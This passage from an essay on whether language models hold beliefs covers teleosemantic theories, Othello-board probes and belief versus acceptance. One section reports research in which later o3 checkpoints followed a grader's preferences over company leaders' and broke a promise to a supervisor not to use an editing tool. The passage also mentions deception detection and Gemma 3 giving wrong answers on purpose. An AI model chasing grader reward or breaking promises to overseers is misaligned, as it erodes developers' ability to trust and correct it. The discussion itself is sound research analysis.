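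In the story about Anna's key, suppose training strengthened an internal state because it was active when the key was on the shelf, which helped the network predict the word "shelf". On this theory, the state's function is to be active when the key is on the shelf. If it is active when the key is in the drawer, it has failed, even if the next word is "shelf" for some other reason. Step 4 of the objection is based only on the final reward and leaves out how the state helped to earn it.

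*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sketches how a related theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea might apply to language models. On this theory, a state represents something if the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task, and if selection or learning made that performance stable. Harding finds it unclear which stage of training determines a language model's function. Although engineers specify exactly what training rewards, companies train a model in several stages with different rewards.

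Hofweber and colleagues could answer that Millikan's theory explains only how a state can be about a key, which they already grant. They could add that someone can also imagine a key on a shelf, and imagining isn't defective when it is false. Millikan's defenders could reply that the network relies on the state as a guide to the story, and nobody relies on an idle daydream that way.

The other answer is more damaging. An internal state's function depends on what explains its success, and in a model that predicts human text, the explanation is often that the state matches what writers think. If most writers place Reno east of Los Angeles, a state that puts it there improves prediction. Its function would be to track common opinion, so it would be working properly even though Reno is actually west of Los Angeles. This can't happen in Othello, because the moves determine the board. The theory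 therefore makes truth the standard for some of a predictor's states and common opinion the standard for others.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) uses theories of this kind to ask how a model's internal states could have meaning of their own. It concludes that some models have the right causal history for this, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning. Hofweber and colleagues also think the further training on ratings makes a difference.

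### Can later training turn the states into beliefs?

When people rate a chatbot's answers, they can reward truth as well as helpfulness or brevity. Training then favours internal states that help produce true answers, so truth becomes part of what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such states can become beliefs. They think the same could happen if developers trained a model on text they chose because it was true, but not if the text merely happened to be true.

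Raters reward what they think is true. If they mistakenly believe that humans have exactly five senses, training will reward that answer. A model could also get good ratings by predicting what raters believe instead of what is true.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might do what its developers want or what it expects the grader to reward, and its behaviour looks the same either way when the two agree.

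The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them with invented documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that the company's leaders preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leaders'.

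They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set the leaders against users instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often two of the versions broke the promise.

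| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Rewarding truthful answers could produce a similar model, which tells the truth where it expects a grader to reward the truth. During training, it would score as well as a model that aimed at truth everywhere.

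This is a reason to doubt Hofweber and colleagues' claim, but not a test of it. The evidence comes from a single training run, which was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

Giving honest answers is also different from having accurate internal states. To score well with a grader, a model needs to be right about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its newer model, Claude Fable 5. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in the model. When they steered the model's activity against this representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour accurate internal states about the grader even if it fails to make a model truthful.

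### Seven conditions and one Othello board

Harding and Herrmann and Levinstein put less weight on a state's history. They list what the state must do in the system now.

Harding uses three familiar conditions for a representation: it carries information, the system uses it, and it can be wrong. To test for use, researchers would erase the information, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the system does worse. Smoke, an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, fails the third condition because it carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. To test for an actual misrepresentation, researchers would find a case where the representation is wrong, correct it, and check that the output improves.

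*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions are for something more specific, an internal marker of which statements are true. They are:

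- Accuracy: the marker is right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent answers, doesn't change when someone rewords a statement, and works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way that a person relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

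A marker can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't include misrepresentation as a condition, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

The Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games is a good test case.

| Condition | Result for the internal board |
|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | Met: probes can read the board |
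| Use | Met: editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Possible misrepresentation | Met: an edited board is wrong about the game |
| Coherence | Partly met |
| Uniformity | Hardly applies, since the network has only one subject |

The probe is a poor test of coherence, because it assigns exactly one label to each square and so could never report that a square was both empty and occupied. Vafa and colleagues' compression test is better. It checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two orders of moves that lead to the same position, much as two wordings of a sentence should get the same answer. The network nearly always passed, but nothing suggests that it can represent a combination such as "D5 is white or E6 is empty" and mark it as true.

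The board therefore meets all of Harding's conditions for a representation, but has only some of what Herrmann and Levinstein look for in a belief. This is partly because their criteria are meant to help researchers read the beliefs of general-purpose language models. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect what satisfies it to change as probing methods improve. They say a network that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense.

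### Why behaviour matters

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because a language model's behaviour is so limited. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that looking inside isn't enough, because a probe can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent and argue on that basis, whatever she believes. Acceptance, like belief, guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so it could pass the same tests.

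Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer, for example, might not trust her client with her own savings. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the system does. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes, and a single degree of belief still predicted most answers from the best models, which looks more like belief than acceptance. Researchers can't run this test on the Othello network because it does the same task in every context.

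Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind go further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and define belief in terms of behaviour. They follow Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. For example, a dog that wants a steak and believes that nobody is watching will probably take the steak.

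They argue that the beliefs of current language models may be underdetermined, meaning that several different sets of beliefs could fit everything a model does. They give three reasons:

- Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are unknown.
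- A prompt can change the belief it is meant to test. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of this. With less plausible roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked.
- A chatbot's only actions are its statements. When a person's statements conflict, their other actions may show which one they believe.

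One of their examples shows how hard it can be to interpret an answer. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter might have been an attempt to mislead the user, or the model might have taken the request for one letter as an instruction about how to refuse. The explanation makes deception less likely, since it would reveal the deception to the user.

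Human beliefs are also vague in some details. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home but has no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The problem is worse for language models, because it can be unclear whether they hold even the main belief.

Models that use tools provide better evidence, because what they do can contradict what they say. For example, o3 promised not to use the editing tool and then used it. But Højmark and colleagues still have to assume that the documents implanted the intended belief. If the two copies behave alike, the model may not care what the grader wants, or it may not have taken in the documents, and they accept that they couldn't tell which from that result alone.

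### What could an experiment settle?

Two companies could train identical networks on the same books in the same order, even if one chose the books because they were true and the other because they were cheap. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, only the first network could have beliefs. But both networks would have the same weights, so every probe, edit and question would give the same result. This part of the dispute is about when to use the word "belief", and no experiment on the networks could settle it.

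But a system that aims at truth should sometimes give different answers from one that aims only at prediction. Suppose people often ask online whether a certain painting is a forgery, and 60 per cent of the replies are "yes". When others ask whether it is genuine, 60 per cent of the replies are also "yes". A network that only predicts replies should give "yes" a probability of 0.6 in both cases. As degrees of belief, these numbers are incoherent, because the probability that the painting is a forgery and the probability that it is genuine should add up to one.

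| Probabilities of "forgery" and "genuine" | Squared distance from the truth, whichever is true | Extra prediction loss per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the painting is a forgery, but it predicts the replies less well. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent degrees of belief always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible case. If training for truthfulness gives a model's states a new standard, the model's probabilities should become more coherent, including on subjects the training didn't cover.

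Hofweber and colleagues cite related work in which a network's probabilities tracked how inconsistent its training text was. They think this largely supports the idea that norms of rationality affect models, but one would expect the same result from a network that simply predicts its text.

Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train a model to correct some popular misconceptions and check whether it also corrects others. They could then give one copy documents in which the grader rewards truth, and another copy documents in which it rewards whatever most people believe. If the second copy returned to the misconceptions, both in its answers and in practical tasks that depend on the facts, the original training had taught the model to satisfy its grader. If it changed only its answers and still relied on the truth in those tasks, it would have something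 much closer to a hidden belief.
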